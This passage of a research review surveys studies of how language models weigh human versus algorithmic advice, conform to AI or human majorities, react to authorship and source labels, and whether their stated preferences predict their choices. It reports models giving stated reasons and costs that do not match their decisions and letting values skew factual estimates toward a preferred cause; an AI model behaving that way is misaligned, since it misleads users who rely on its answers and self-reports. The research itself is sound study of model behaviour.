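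In one experiment, the prompt then added that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or language models had all given the same answer. Bajaj and Tiganj chose that answer at random, so it was right about half the time regardless of who was said to have given it. The table shows how often the tested models gave the wrong answer when a group of nine had endorsed it.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models |
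|---|---|---|
| Reading | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Without advice, the models got 10 to 12% of the reading questions wrong. Advice from nine language models raised their error rate by about five percentage points, while advice from nine experts raised it by about 25. Nine friends had about as much influence as nine language models.

For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj could also measure the probabilities of its answers to the reading questions. When a group of nine endorsed the wrong answer, the odds of that answer rose about 2,900-fold if the group were experts, 40-fold if they were language models and 10-fold if they were friends. The model's final answers changed much less than these increases might suggest, because when a model is very confident, the odds of a wrong answer can rise a lot while its probability stays below 50%.

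Another of their experiments is closer to the bet, because the model had to choose between opposite answers that the prompt attributed to a human and a language model. When the human was an expert, models that changed their original answer switched to the expert's 91% of the time on reading questions, 95% on reasoning and 81% on moral judgments. When the human was a friend, the figures were 40%, 38% and 28%, so most changes were towards the language model's answer.

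These percentages leave out the replies in which the models kept their original answer, which were the great majority. We can include them by working out how often each source changed an answer that it disagreed with. Bajaj and Tiganj presented every question twice, swapping the two sources' answers, so the human disagreed with the model's original answer in exactly half of the prompts. On reading questions with an expert, the models changed 7.12% of their answers, and 91.2% of those changes went to the expert. The expert therefore succeeded in

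7.12% × 0.912 ÷ 0.5 = 13%

of the prompts in which the expert disagreed with the model. The same calculation gives the other figures:

| Questions | Expert changed the answer | Language model changed it, against an expert | Friend changed the answer | Language model changed it, against a friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 13% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Reasoning | 13% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Moral judgment | 21% | 5% | 5% | 14% |

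The models usually kept their own answer, even when an expert disagreed. When they did change it, the source's expertise seems to have mattered more than whether the source was human, since a friend had less influence than a language model.

The comparison was also uneven because the prompt described the human as "a domain expert" and the machine only as "an LLM", much as the trust question compares a cardiologist with an unnamed algorithm. The prompts contained no track records, so siding with the expert was a sensible guess. Bajaj and Tiganj did not test a language model described as an expert.

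### How much weight a model gives to human advice

A model that receives two numerical forecasts can give an answer between them instead of choosing one. In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) measured how close ChatGPT-4's answers were to each forecast. The forecasts came from an earlier experiment on human judgment. In every round, ChatGPT-4 saw how both sources had done in the previous round, the true value from that round and two new forecasts. It then gave its own final prediction and rated its trust in each source.

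Feng and colleagues described the two sources as two humans, two machine learning models, one of each or two unknown agents. They ran each pairing in both orders, with 200 rounds per run, and calculated the weight on a source as

weight on source 1 = |prediction 2 − final| ÷ (|prediction 1 − final| + |prediction 2 − final|)

If the human predicts 100, the machine predicts 200 and ChatGPT-4 answers 140, the human's prediction has a weight of 60 ÷ (40 + 60), or 60%.

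After adjusting for each source's most recent error, Feng and colleagues found that the human label lowered the weight by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points compared with an unknown source. The machine learning label made no significant difference. The largest discount occurred when the less accurate source came second in the prompt.

This effect is very small. In the experiment where both sources made large errors, the human label lowered the weight by 1.5 points, while individual weights typically differed from the regression's prediction by about 20 points. An error about five units larger in the previous round would have lowered a source's weight as much as the human label did. Feng and colleagues give *p* < 0.01 in their text, but the coefficient (−1.524) and its standard error (0.729) imply a *p*-value of about 0.04. The evidence is weaker still because the two weights in a round always add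 up to 100%, so the 7,164 observations are mirror-image pairs from half as many rounds.

Feng and colleagues also conclude that ChatGPT-4 penalised human errors more severely than machine errors. Their own regression gives almost equal penalties:

| Source | Change in weight for each unit of error |
|---|---|
| Unknown | −0.226 |
| Human | −0.226 − 0.063 = −0.289 |
| Machine learning model | −0.226 − 0.075 = −0.301 |

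ChatGPT-4 gave the human slightly less weight than the machine throughout, starting about 1.8 points lower, but it didn't react more harshly when the human was wrong. The two weights fell at practically the same rate, and if anything the machine lost slightly more for an error. As in the workshop study, a lower weight should not be mistaken for a larger drop.

ChatGPT-4's trust ratings only sometimes matched its weights. When both sources made large errors, its stated trust did not differ significantly between the labels, although its weights did. When both made small errors, it rated the human 2.4 points below an unknown source and the machine 1.4 points below, so the human ranked last in both ratings and weights. Feng and colleagues suggest that calling the human an expert could reduce the discount. The GPT-3.5 experiments and those by Bajaj and Tiganj make this plausible, but Feng and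 colleagues report no test of it.

### AI majorities and human majorities

People often go along with a group even when it is plainly wrong. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether language models do this more readily when the group consists of other AIs. They used 12 open-weight (downloadable) models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all from series that were already old when the paper appeared in September 2026 (Llama 3, Gemma 2 and 3, and Qwen 2.5). The nine tasks included comparing line lengths, answering science questions and solving logic puzzles.

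Each model first answered a question alone. If its answer was right, the question appeared again in a fresh prompt, this time with the same wrong answer from seven scripted participants. The prompt described the model as an AI assistant, some participants as "AI assistants like you" and others as human. A label next to each answer identified its source.

The table shows how often the models switched from their correct answer to the group's wrong one. The right-hand column gives the results when the models were asked to explain their reasoning before answering.

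| Label on the seven participants | Answer only | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Human participants | 11.8% | 7.4% |

Without reasoning, the AI label significantly increased agreement with the group (*p* = 0.008). The human label did not change it significantly (*p* = 0.30), perhaps because, as Soffer and colleagues suggest, models already treat unlabelled study participants as human. Compared directly, agreement was 5.6 points higher with AI groups than with human groups (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 7.8). Step-by-step reasoning halved agreement with an unlabelled group and reduced the difference between AI and human groups to a nonsignificant 0.8 points.

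The result may have little to do with AI as such. Soffer and colleagues also sorted the participants into groups that had nothing to do with the task:

| How the prompt divided participants | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green groups | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |

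Dividing groups by meaningless colours produced a difference more than twice as large as dividing them into AIs and humans. The models apparently followed whichever group the prompt described as theirs, and they discounted humans less than any other outsiders.

A claim to be reliable also influenced the models more than being an AI did. When the prompt described a majority that gave a wrong answer as "safety-audited" or "safety-aligned", without telling the model whether it had the same status, the models adopted the wrong answer 19.6% of the time, compared with 6.2% for a majority without the credential. The credential had nothing to do with science questions or line lengths, so the models had less reason to follow it than to follow the domain experts in Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts.

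Replacing one of the seven AI participants with a human who gave the correct answer raised agreement with the other six from 17.4% to 20.0%. With step-by-step reasoning, the same change lowered agreement from 8.1% to 6.9%.

These results agree with those of Bajaj and Tiganj more than the papers' titles suggest. In one study, models sided with a language model over a friend. In the other, they followed AI assistants more than unspecified human participants. Humans had greater influence only when the prompt called them experts.

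### Labels and machine-written text

All of these experiments use a label to tell the model who is speaking. A model can also favour machines without any label, by preferring the way they write. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked which product they recommended. They did the same with scientific abstracts and film plot summaries. In an earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (2024), they print the product question, in which they tell the model that a client needs a decision even if the products are practically identical.

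Machine-written text could simply be better, so Laurito and colleagues also asked people to choose without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the machine-written text:

| Items | People, GPT-4 text | Models, GPT-4 text | People, GPT-3.5 text | Models, GPT-3.5 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
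| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

People preferred the human-written product descriptions, while models strongly preferred the machine-written ones. The contrast is much weaker for papers and films, and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, so the smaller differences could easily come from the tastes of a few individuals.

The order of the items mattered too. Llama 3.1 70B chose whichever product came first 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so this order effect couldn't create a preference for machine-written text, but it may have hidden part of one.

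Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, separated the two influences by keeping the texts the same and changing the labels. They used 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage. Then 13 language models and 556 people chose which of the two better matched the intended style.

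| Labels | Models chose GPT-4's passage | People chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| Correct | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 64.1% | 61.5% |

Without labels, the models had no preference for machine-written text. Swapping the labels changed the models' choices by 34 points, compared with 14 for people, and the models always shifted towards the passage with the human label. They responded similarly to the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the effect.

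A model can therefore prefer machine-written text in one setting and rate text lower when it is labeled as machine-written in another. The betting test involves only the label, because both agents' predictions are ones and zeros, with no writing style for a model to prefer. The results of Laurito and colleagues are evidence of a different bias, not of a preference for algorithms as forecasters.

Labels can also change a rating without changing what a model does. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) showed models an answer and attributed it either to the model itself or to another model. Averaged over 40 model versions, ratings were 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the answer was labeled as the model's own. But in a matched test of 34 versions, every version corrected every wrong answer under both labels. The test had no human label, and because every error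 was corrected, it can't show whether the label would matter for mistakes that are harder to spot.

### What each test measured

| Study and models | What the model saw | What it had to do | Which way it leaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues, workshop study: GPT-3.5 | Forecasts from a statistical model, from itself or a supposed human, from both or from neither | Choose whose forecast to use for a promised dollar | Usually towards the statistical model, though less after seeing its forecasts; towards the expert on heart disease and recidivism |
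| Bajaj and Tiganj: four models | Opposite answers from a human and a language model, with no track records | Answer a yes-or-no question | Towards an expert over a language model, but towards a language model over a friend |
| Feng and colleagues: ChatGPT-4 | Two numerical predictions and both sources' latest results | Combine them into one prediction | Very slightly away from the human |
| Soffer and colleagues: 12 open-weight models | The same wrong answer from seven AI or human participants | Answer a multiple-choice question | Towards the AI group, with no clear difference after step-by-step reasoning |
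| Laurito and colleagues: five models | Unlabelled descriptions by a person and a language model | Recommend a product, paper or film | Towards the machine-written description, most strongly for products |
| Haverals and Martin: 13 models | Two literary passages with correct, swapped or no labels | Choose the better match for a style | Towards the passage labelled as human |
| Satla and Nagaraj: 40 versions for ratings, 34 for corrections | An answer labelled as the model's own or another model's | Rate the answer or correct it | Slightly towards its own in ratings, with no difference in corrections |

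## Whether models' words predict their choices on other subjects

Language models' ratings of humans and algorithms differ from their bets, and they also say one thing and choose another on moral principles, news outlets and how bad a wrong diagnosis is. On a few subjects, though, their words predict their choices almost perfectly. The prediction is usually better when the question closely resembles the choice.

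### General principles and concrete scenarios

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) pairs each of 23 general questions, on subjects such as risk, fairness and morality, with several concrete scenarios. One question is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching scenarios, a self-driving car will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into one other person or, in another version, two.

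To measure how firmly a model held a principle, Gu and colleagues put the general question in ten more wordings and counted how often the model endorsed the principle. They then counted how often its choices in the scenarios followed it. The shift is the difference between the two:

*D* = |P(follows the principle in scenarios) − P(endorses it in general)|

If a model endorses a principle in 90% of wordings and follows it in 50% of scenarios, *D* is 0.4. *D* averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 shifted most on reciprocity (0.617, compared with 0.288 for Gemini), while Gemini shifted more than GPT-4.1 on moral questions (0.423, compared with 0.241).

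Chance accounts for some of this. Random variation pushes the average up because *D* can't be negative. Many of the reported values are consistent with 11 versions of the general question and seven scenarios. With numbers that small, a model that answered at random in both settings would have an average *D* of about 0.19.

The general question and the scenario also sometimes cover different things. One question is whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner, but in the scenario the model plays a man called Peter and chooses which of two women he likes. Another is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes, but in the scenario the model has to choose "she" or "he" for a nurse, with no neutral option.

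### Letting models answer "it depends"

When a model is forced to choose, its answer doesn't show whether it has a preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters, using 24 models and 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They measured stated preferences by asking each model which value should take priority in every possible pair. They measured revealed preferences with 3,000 dilemmas in which each of two actions supports different values. For example, if a model reports a lie that would have saved a life, that might count as a win for truthfulness and a loss for protection and care. This gives each model two rankings of the 16 values, one from what it says and one from what it chooses.

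Spearman's rank correlation, written *ρ*, measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when the order is identical, −1 when it is reversed and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. If *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* is the number of items, then

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Here is an invented example with five values:

| Value | Rank in words | Rank in choices | *d*² |
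|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Privacy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Care | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Justice | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Creativity | 5 | 4 | 1 |

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × 4 ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.8

Mahajan and colleagues compared the rankings under three arrangements, which differed in where the models could answer "equal" or "depends":

| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | About 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B, with wide variation between models |
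| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | About 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B, and higher across models generally |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

With 16 values, a correlation of 0.2 means a value's two ranks typically differ by about six places. At 0.7, they still differ by three or four.

The results depend on how a study handles neutral answers, which Mahajan and colleagues leave out of the rankings. Suppose a model firmly prefers truthfulness to privacy in 20 questions out of 100 and has no preference in the other 80. If it is forced to choose, its picks in those 80 may depend on the wording. If the wording leads it to pick privacy in 70% of them, truthfulness wins only 20 + 24 = 44 of the 100 questions and ranks below privacy. If the model can answer "it depends" to those 80 instead, they are left out and truthfulness wins all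 20 of the remaining questions.

Leaving out neutral answers is a problem when few other answers remain. Some Mistral models answered nearly every dilemma neutrally. If a model is neutral on 98% of 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 answers are left to rank 16 values, so its ranking is mostly noise. A correlation near zero then doesn't mean that the model's words contradict its choices. A model that answers "it depends" to both kinds of question is consistent, but the method discards the neutral answers that show this.

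The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 may be only partly due to the neutral options, because Mahajan and colleagues also seem to have replaced the varied wordings of the original stated questions with five that are more uniform. Testing forced choices with the new wordings would separate the two effects.

They also tried to make each model's choices match its stated ranking by putting the ranking into its standing instructions and telling it to follow the order strictly. This rarely brought the choices closer to the ranking, and it moved the Claude models' choices further from it.

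The comparison of trust ratings with bets is most like the second arrangement, because a model could give both agents the same rating but lost 100 dollars if it didn't bet. For values, this arrangement produced the closest match between words and choices, yet the 2024 models' ratings still didn't match their bets. The lack of a neutral option in the bets therefore probably doesn't fully explain the mismatch, although equal ratings are only a rough substitute for "it depends".

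### Which sources models favour

Choosing between sources of information is closer to choosing between a cardiologist and an algorithm. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, asked 12 models directly which of two news outlets, academic publications or online shops was better. They also showed the models two equivalent articles under different outlets' names and asked which met higher journalistic standards, so any consistent preference had to come from the name.

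Agreement between the two rankings varied widely across models and types of source, and the models showed stronger preferences when asked directly. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but those with more followers when selecting articles. The models were more consistent on academic publications, favouring higher citation scores in both tests.

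Some of the disagreement between models' words and their choices may be sensible, because a good choice can depend on the topic and the direct question mentions no topic. When recommending reading, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% of the time for papers on computer vision.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, measured how much a source's name matters by swapping names while keeping the content fixed. They first identified which websites each of 12 models favoured or avoided when searching for products, accommodation and research papers. They then took pairs of items that met the same requirements, one from a favoured site and one from an avoided site, and showed each pair with the original names and with the names exchanged. The table gives the results for four of the models, as the increase in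 how often they chose an item when it carried the favoured name:

| Model | Shopping | Accommodation | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 points | 20.1 points | 14.1 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.5 points | 13.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 points | 14.9 points | 21.4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.8 points | 2.5 points | 16.1 points |

The accommodation results for Gemini and Llama 4 Scout are not statistically significant. Effects would presumably be smaller for pairs of sites where a model had no strong preference.

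Song and colleagues also looked at search results in which one item met one fewer requirement than another. When a model chose exactly one of the two, it typically chose the worse item 68% of the time if that item came from a favoured site and the better one came from an avoided site. With the sites reversed, the figure was 2%. As in the 2024 bets on algorithms with worse records, a name outweighed visible evidence. But Song and colleagues didn't ask the models which sites they preferred, so the experiment can't show a gap between words and choices.

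Names seem to matter more when information is missing. All five models tested chose the favoured site less often when the same suitable price was added to both products, with drops of 2.8 to 28.3 percentage points. Telling the models that the site had no relation to the price made almost no difference.

### The costs and reasons that models report

Medical diagnosis is a closer parallel to the bets because the patient either has the disease or doesn't. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models descriptions of patients and asked how likely each patient was to be ill. In separate prompts, the models had to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers also asked the models how bad a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral would be.

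These costs imply a rule for making decisions. Leaving deferral aside, a model that believes the probability of illness is *p* should diagnose it when

*p* × cost of a missed illness > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

If a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, the model should diagnose whenever *p* is above 20%. If it starts diagnosing only above 50%, it is acting as if the two mistakes were equally bad. Yamin and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to infer costs from the models' decisions, then checked how many decisions matched the reported costs and how many matched the inferred ones:

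| Model | Match with reported costs | Match with inferred costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The comparison favours the inferred costs, because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions. But the costs that GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning matched fewer than a third of the decisions, which is worse than picking one of the three options at random. The models tended to exaggerate how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm.

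A model's stated reasons can also be unreliable when it gives them together with its choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software packages, with and without extended reasoning. Each option had a low, medium or high level of four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy. A simple statistical model of past choices predicted 80.4% of new ones, so the choices followed a pattern. But the attribute that the language model named as most important matched the one identified by the statistical model only 61% of the time.

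Even 61% is not far above chance. The chosen option is often better on only one or two attributes, so naming one of those at random would match roughly half the time. The rate also varies widely, from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policies.

### When words do predict choices

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) had five models choose between 72 possible donation recipients, then tested whether these stated preferences predicted their behavior in separate conversations. The figures in the table are rank correlations, and the ranges cover all five models.

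| Behaviour | Link with stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing 100,000 dollars among recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing donation advice more often for less preferred recipients | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly to earn a recipient money | Positive in two models, negative in one, unclear in two |
| Completing tasks with software tools to earn a recipient money | None found |

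The models' preferences predicted their advice almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I support?" are nearly the same question. The link weakened as the behaviour became less like answering the preference question. Where preferences did predict accuracy on the reading questions, the effect was tiny. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred.

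Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found the same limit in writing tasks. Their estimates of seven models' preferences correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices between outcomes. But promising a preferred outcome for the best essay, abstract, incident report or translation didn't improve the writing. Judges favoured the text written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to make an effort, judges favoured the resulting text 76.8% of the time. A preference can therefore predict a model's choices without affecting the quality of its work. The betting test measures choices, so this failure has little bearing on it.

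Models' ratings also agreed with their choices in *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026). Models rated their motivation for tasks, then, in a separate session, chose one of two tasks and carried it out. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher than the other on average.

Models' stated preferences can predict their choices even when they are asked to choose at random. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models score 100 leisure activities, then asked them in a new conversation to pick randomly between two of them. GPT-5.5's scores correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. When it could use a clock as a source of randomness, the correlation fell only to 0.53, because it often decided how to turn the time into a choice after seeing the time. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation was 0.14.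 Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

Models' values can also affect their factual answers. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that the user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate was above a threshold. Most models' estimates moved towards the side that helped the good cause.

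Whether the question and the choice are in the same conversation matters as well. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models specific questions about their attitudes and intentions, then tested the behaviour in question. Within a single conversation, answers and behaviour had an average correlation of 0.40, leaving aside a test of implicit bias. Broad personality questionnaires predicted almost nothing. Separating the questions from the tests had very different effects on different behaviours:

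| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting confidence honestly | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Going along with others' answers | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

A model that has just stated an intention can see its own words and act to match them. Bo and colleagues collected ratings and bets in separate prompts, so the right-hand column, where the conversations were separate, is the better comparison with their study. In that column, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clear positive link overall between their words and their choices.

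Models' stated preferences may match their choices less well when the money is imaginary. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' answers to preference questions to predict their choices in games with payoffs for themselves, a partner and the environment. The predictions differed from the actual choices most consistently on the model's own payoff.

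### How far this applies to humans and algorithms

These results make the 2024 gap less surprising. Answers to questions with little context often predict specific choices poorly, and the trust question gives little context. Models' answers to it could therefore differ from their bets even if they had no special attitude towards algorithms.

But a weak link between words and choices can't explain why the models tended to bet on the algorithm. If their bets were unrelated to their ratings and otherwise unbiased, the bets would have split about evenly. Instead, five of the eight models favoured the algorithm on every task.

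The analogy is weakest where a choice can be wrong. A model that ranks truthfulness above privacy can reasonably protect someone's privacy in a particular dilemma, so most of the studies of values can't show whether a model's words or its choices are wrong. In the betting test, the track records show which bets are mistakes, regardless of what the model said earlier.

The two measures also capture different things. A correlation is unaffected by any overall lean, so it could be perfect even if a model's ratings favoured the human by 30 points too much on every task. The stated-revealed ratio captures the overall lean but not whether the ratings and bets rank the tasks similarly. Correlating the ratings with the bets would help measure that, but the two tests share only six tasks, and a rank correlation across six items has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

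Newer models that choose well when one track record is clearly better can evidently still rely on names when the evidence is even. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout were both in the January 2026 rerun, in which the models nearly always bet on the better record. In the source-swap experiment, however, changing a shop's name moved their choices between equally suitable products by 65 and 49 points, respectively.

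## What could explain the divergence

No experiment has isolated why the 2024 models rated human experts above algorithms and then bet on the algorithms. Bo and colleagues adapted their two tests from separate experiments on people, so the prompts differ in at least five ways:

| | Rating test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | No performance data | Ten past predictions from each agent, with the outcomes |
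| Reply | Two numbers from 1 to 100 | The name of one agent |
| Stake | None | 100 dollars |
| Wording | How much the model would "trust" each agent | Which agent will get a final prediction right |
| Tasks in one prompt | 27 | 1 |

With two settings for each difference, there are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible prompts, and the study compared two of them.

Bo and colleagues say the cause is unclear and suggest two possibilities: training text that expresses aversion to algorithms, and engineering that prepares models to work with algorithmic tools. Several other explanations are plausible, and more than one may be right. One cause could raise the models' ratings of humans while another leads them to bet on algorithms.

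### A general question and a specific record

The rating test is about cardiologists in general, while the betting test is about one cardiologist whose last ten predictions are shown. Someone can think highly of cardiologists and still bet against one who was wrong half the time.

If this were the whole explanation, the divergence would disappear once both tests gave the same information. Models that saw the track records first would rate the better predictor higher, and models that had to bet without them would choose the expert.

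The little evidence on bets without records is mixed. When the models tested by Bajaj and Tiganj changed an answer, they mostly sided with a domain expert over a language model. But in the 2024 workshop study, GPT-3.5 always chose a statistical model over itself before seeing any forecasts. The results may differ because the alternative in that study was GPT-3.5 itself, not a trained expert.

The difference in information could explain much of the measured gap, since the stated-revealed ratio can reach 2 even when the bets are unbiased. But it can't explain bets on an algorithm with the worse record, because in those prompts both the record and the profession's reputation favoured the human.

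### Misreading the record

To use the records, a model has to compare 20 predictions with ten outcomes and keep a total for each agent. A model that can't do this reliably still has to choose one of the agents, and the most obvious remaining difference between them is that one is a human and the other an algorithm.

A simple calculation shows how well this fits. Suppose that a model reads the records correctly in a share *r* of prompts and bets on the better predictor. In the rest, it ignores the records and picks the algorithm with probability *a*. Then

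P(bets on the algorithm when it is stronger) = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*

P(bets on the algorithm when it is weaker) = (1 − *r*) × *a*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *r*. The smaller models of 2024 bet on the algorithm in about 78% of prompts when it was stronger and 69% when it was weaker, so *r* is about 9% and *a* is 69 ÷ 91, or 76%. Applying this to the regressions that Bo and colleagues report for all four groups gives:

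| Models | Reads the records correctly (*r*) | Picks the algorithm otherwise (*a*) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 9% | 76% |
| Larger, 2024 | 64% | 91% |
| Smaller, January 2026 | 92% | 80% |
| Larger, January 2026 | 96% | 89% |

Under these assumptions, almost all of the improvement came from better reading. The tendency to fall back on the algorithm did not clearly decline. But the 2026 values of *a* are very uncertain because they depend on the few prompts those models got wrong. Real models also probably don't switch cleanly between reading and guessing.

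Research on gambles supports the idea that calculation makes models less sensitive to wording. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which is worth 10 tokens on average. They measured the sure amount at which each model was indifferent. For OpenAI's full-size models, that amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which on their scale amounts to following the average exactly. The newer models also responded less to the order of the options and the format of the reply.

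Mikaelson and colleagues think these two trends have the same cause. Rewording a question may change a rough judgment, but it doesn't change the result of a calculation. Older models came closer to the average when they saw all the sure amounts together or explained their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier. Similarly, a model that counts correct predictions will reach the same totals whether the column is headed "Cardiologist" or "Algorithm". Claude Opus 5 doesn't fit the trend, as it was more cautious and much less stable than the three other frontier models in the comparison.

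An easy test for misreading would be to write out the totals ("the algorithm was right five times and the cardiologist nine"). If misreading is the problem, even the 2024 models should then almost never bet on the weaker algorithm.

This explanation has a large gap, because it doesn't account for why models fall back on the algorithm. The control with two algorithms suggests that the contrast with a human matters, but it doesn't show why that contrast favours the algorithm. If models that misread the records followed their trust ratings, most of them would have bet on the human. The smaller models of 2024 gave humans the larger advantage in ratings, yet they bet on weak algorithms most often.

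### Distrust of algorithms in human writing

Language models learn by predicting text, most of which people wrote. If that text often expresses doubts about algorithms that hire staff or write songs, a model will tend to give such algorithms low ratings when asked. This would explain why the models' trust gaps in 2024 tended to be larger on tasks where people's were larger. It would also explain why this pattern was stronger in bigger models, which presumably reproduce human writing more faithfully.

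The same pattern could also come from sensible guesses about competence. Navigation software works well and joke-writing software long did not, so people and models could agree about both without sharing any dislike of machines. A researcher could check by asking the model to rate its trust in each agent and estimate the percentage of cases each would get right. If the model expects both to be right in 80% of cases but still trusts the human more, the difference looks like the distaste in Antoniou's theory rather than a belief about ability.

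The survey of human trust appeared in 2019, well before these models, so their training data may have included its results and articles about them. A model could therefore reproduce the finding that people distrust algorithms without having picked up the attitude from everyday writing.

On its own, this explanation predicts that the bets should favour humans too. But human writing about algorithms also includes decades of studies in which simple formulas beat experts, and articles about algorithm aversion usually present rejecting an algorithm as a mistake. A prompt that lists an expert's predictions beside an algorithm's looks much more like those studies than the trust question does, so the 2024 models may have continued a familiar pattern in which the algorithm wins.

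This would explain why models fall back on the algorithm, but nobody seems to have tested it. One test would be to disguise the experiment by putting the same records in a hospital's staffing report, with no mention of bets. If the preference for the algorithm weakened, the resemblance to published research would be a likely cause.

### Training to use tools

Developers train many models to hand parts of a task to other programs, such as calculators, search engines and code interpreters. The training rewards a model when the program's output leads to a correct answer, which could make the model more likely to pass work to algorithms.

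Training in tool use could explain why the models bet on algorithms without changing their trust ratings, because choosing who makes the next prediction is a form of delegation and giving a trust score isn't. If so, models with more of this training should favour algorithms more.

The limited evidence points the other way. Meta promoted tool use as a strength of the Llama 3.1 models when it released them as upgrades to Llama 3. But both Llama 3 models significantly favoured the algorithm on all six tasks, while the two Llama 3.1 models did so in at most five of 12 cases. Developers have since put far more effort into models that work with tools, and the models of January 2026 bet on the weaker algorithm much less often than those of 2024.

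Both comparisons are confounded because the models also differ in how well they read the records. The calculation above tries to separate that skill from the tendency to fall back on the algorithm, and it shows no clear rise in the tendency between 2024 and 2026. A better test would compare the same model before and after its training in tool use. Varying the wording of the bet could also help. A habit of delegating should affect answers to "Which should make the next prediction?" more than answers to "Which was more accurate?", because only the former involves handing over work.

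### Training for acceptable answers

People often give survey answers that they think others will approve of, such as saying they exercise regularly when they don't. Psychologists call this social desirability bias.

Language models can acquire a similar tendency from their training. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually adjust it using human ratings of its answers. If the raters prefer answers that defer to doctors and are modest about AI, the model will learn to give such answers, regardless of which it would choose between a doctor and an algorithm. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* compares the effect of excessive training of this kind to the experimenter effect, in which participants respond to what they think the researcher expects.

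Bo and colleagues point to a parallel in work on stereotypes by Bai and colleagues, who found that models whose direct answers seemed unbiased still showed biased associations in indirect tests. A trust question resembles the direct test, since its subject is obvious and the model has no evidence to weigh. A bet on two columns of predictions less obviously tests attitudes to AI.

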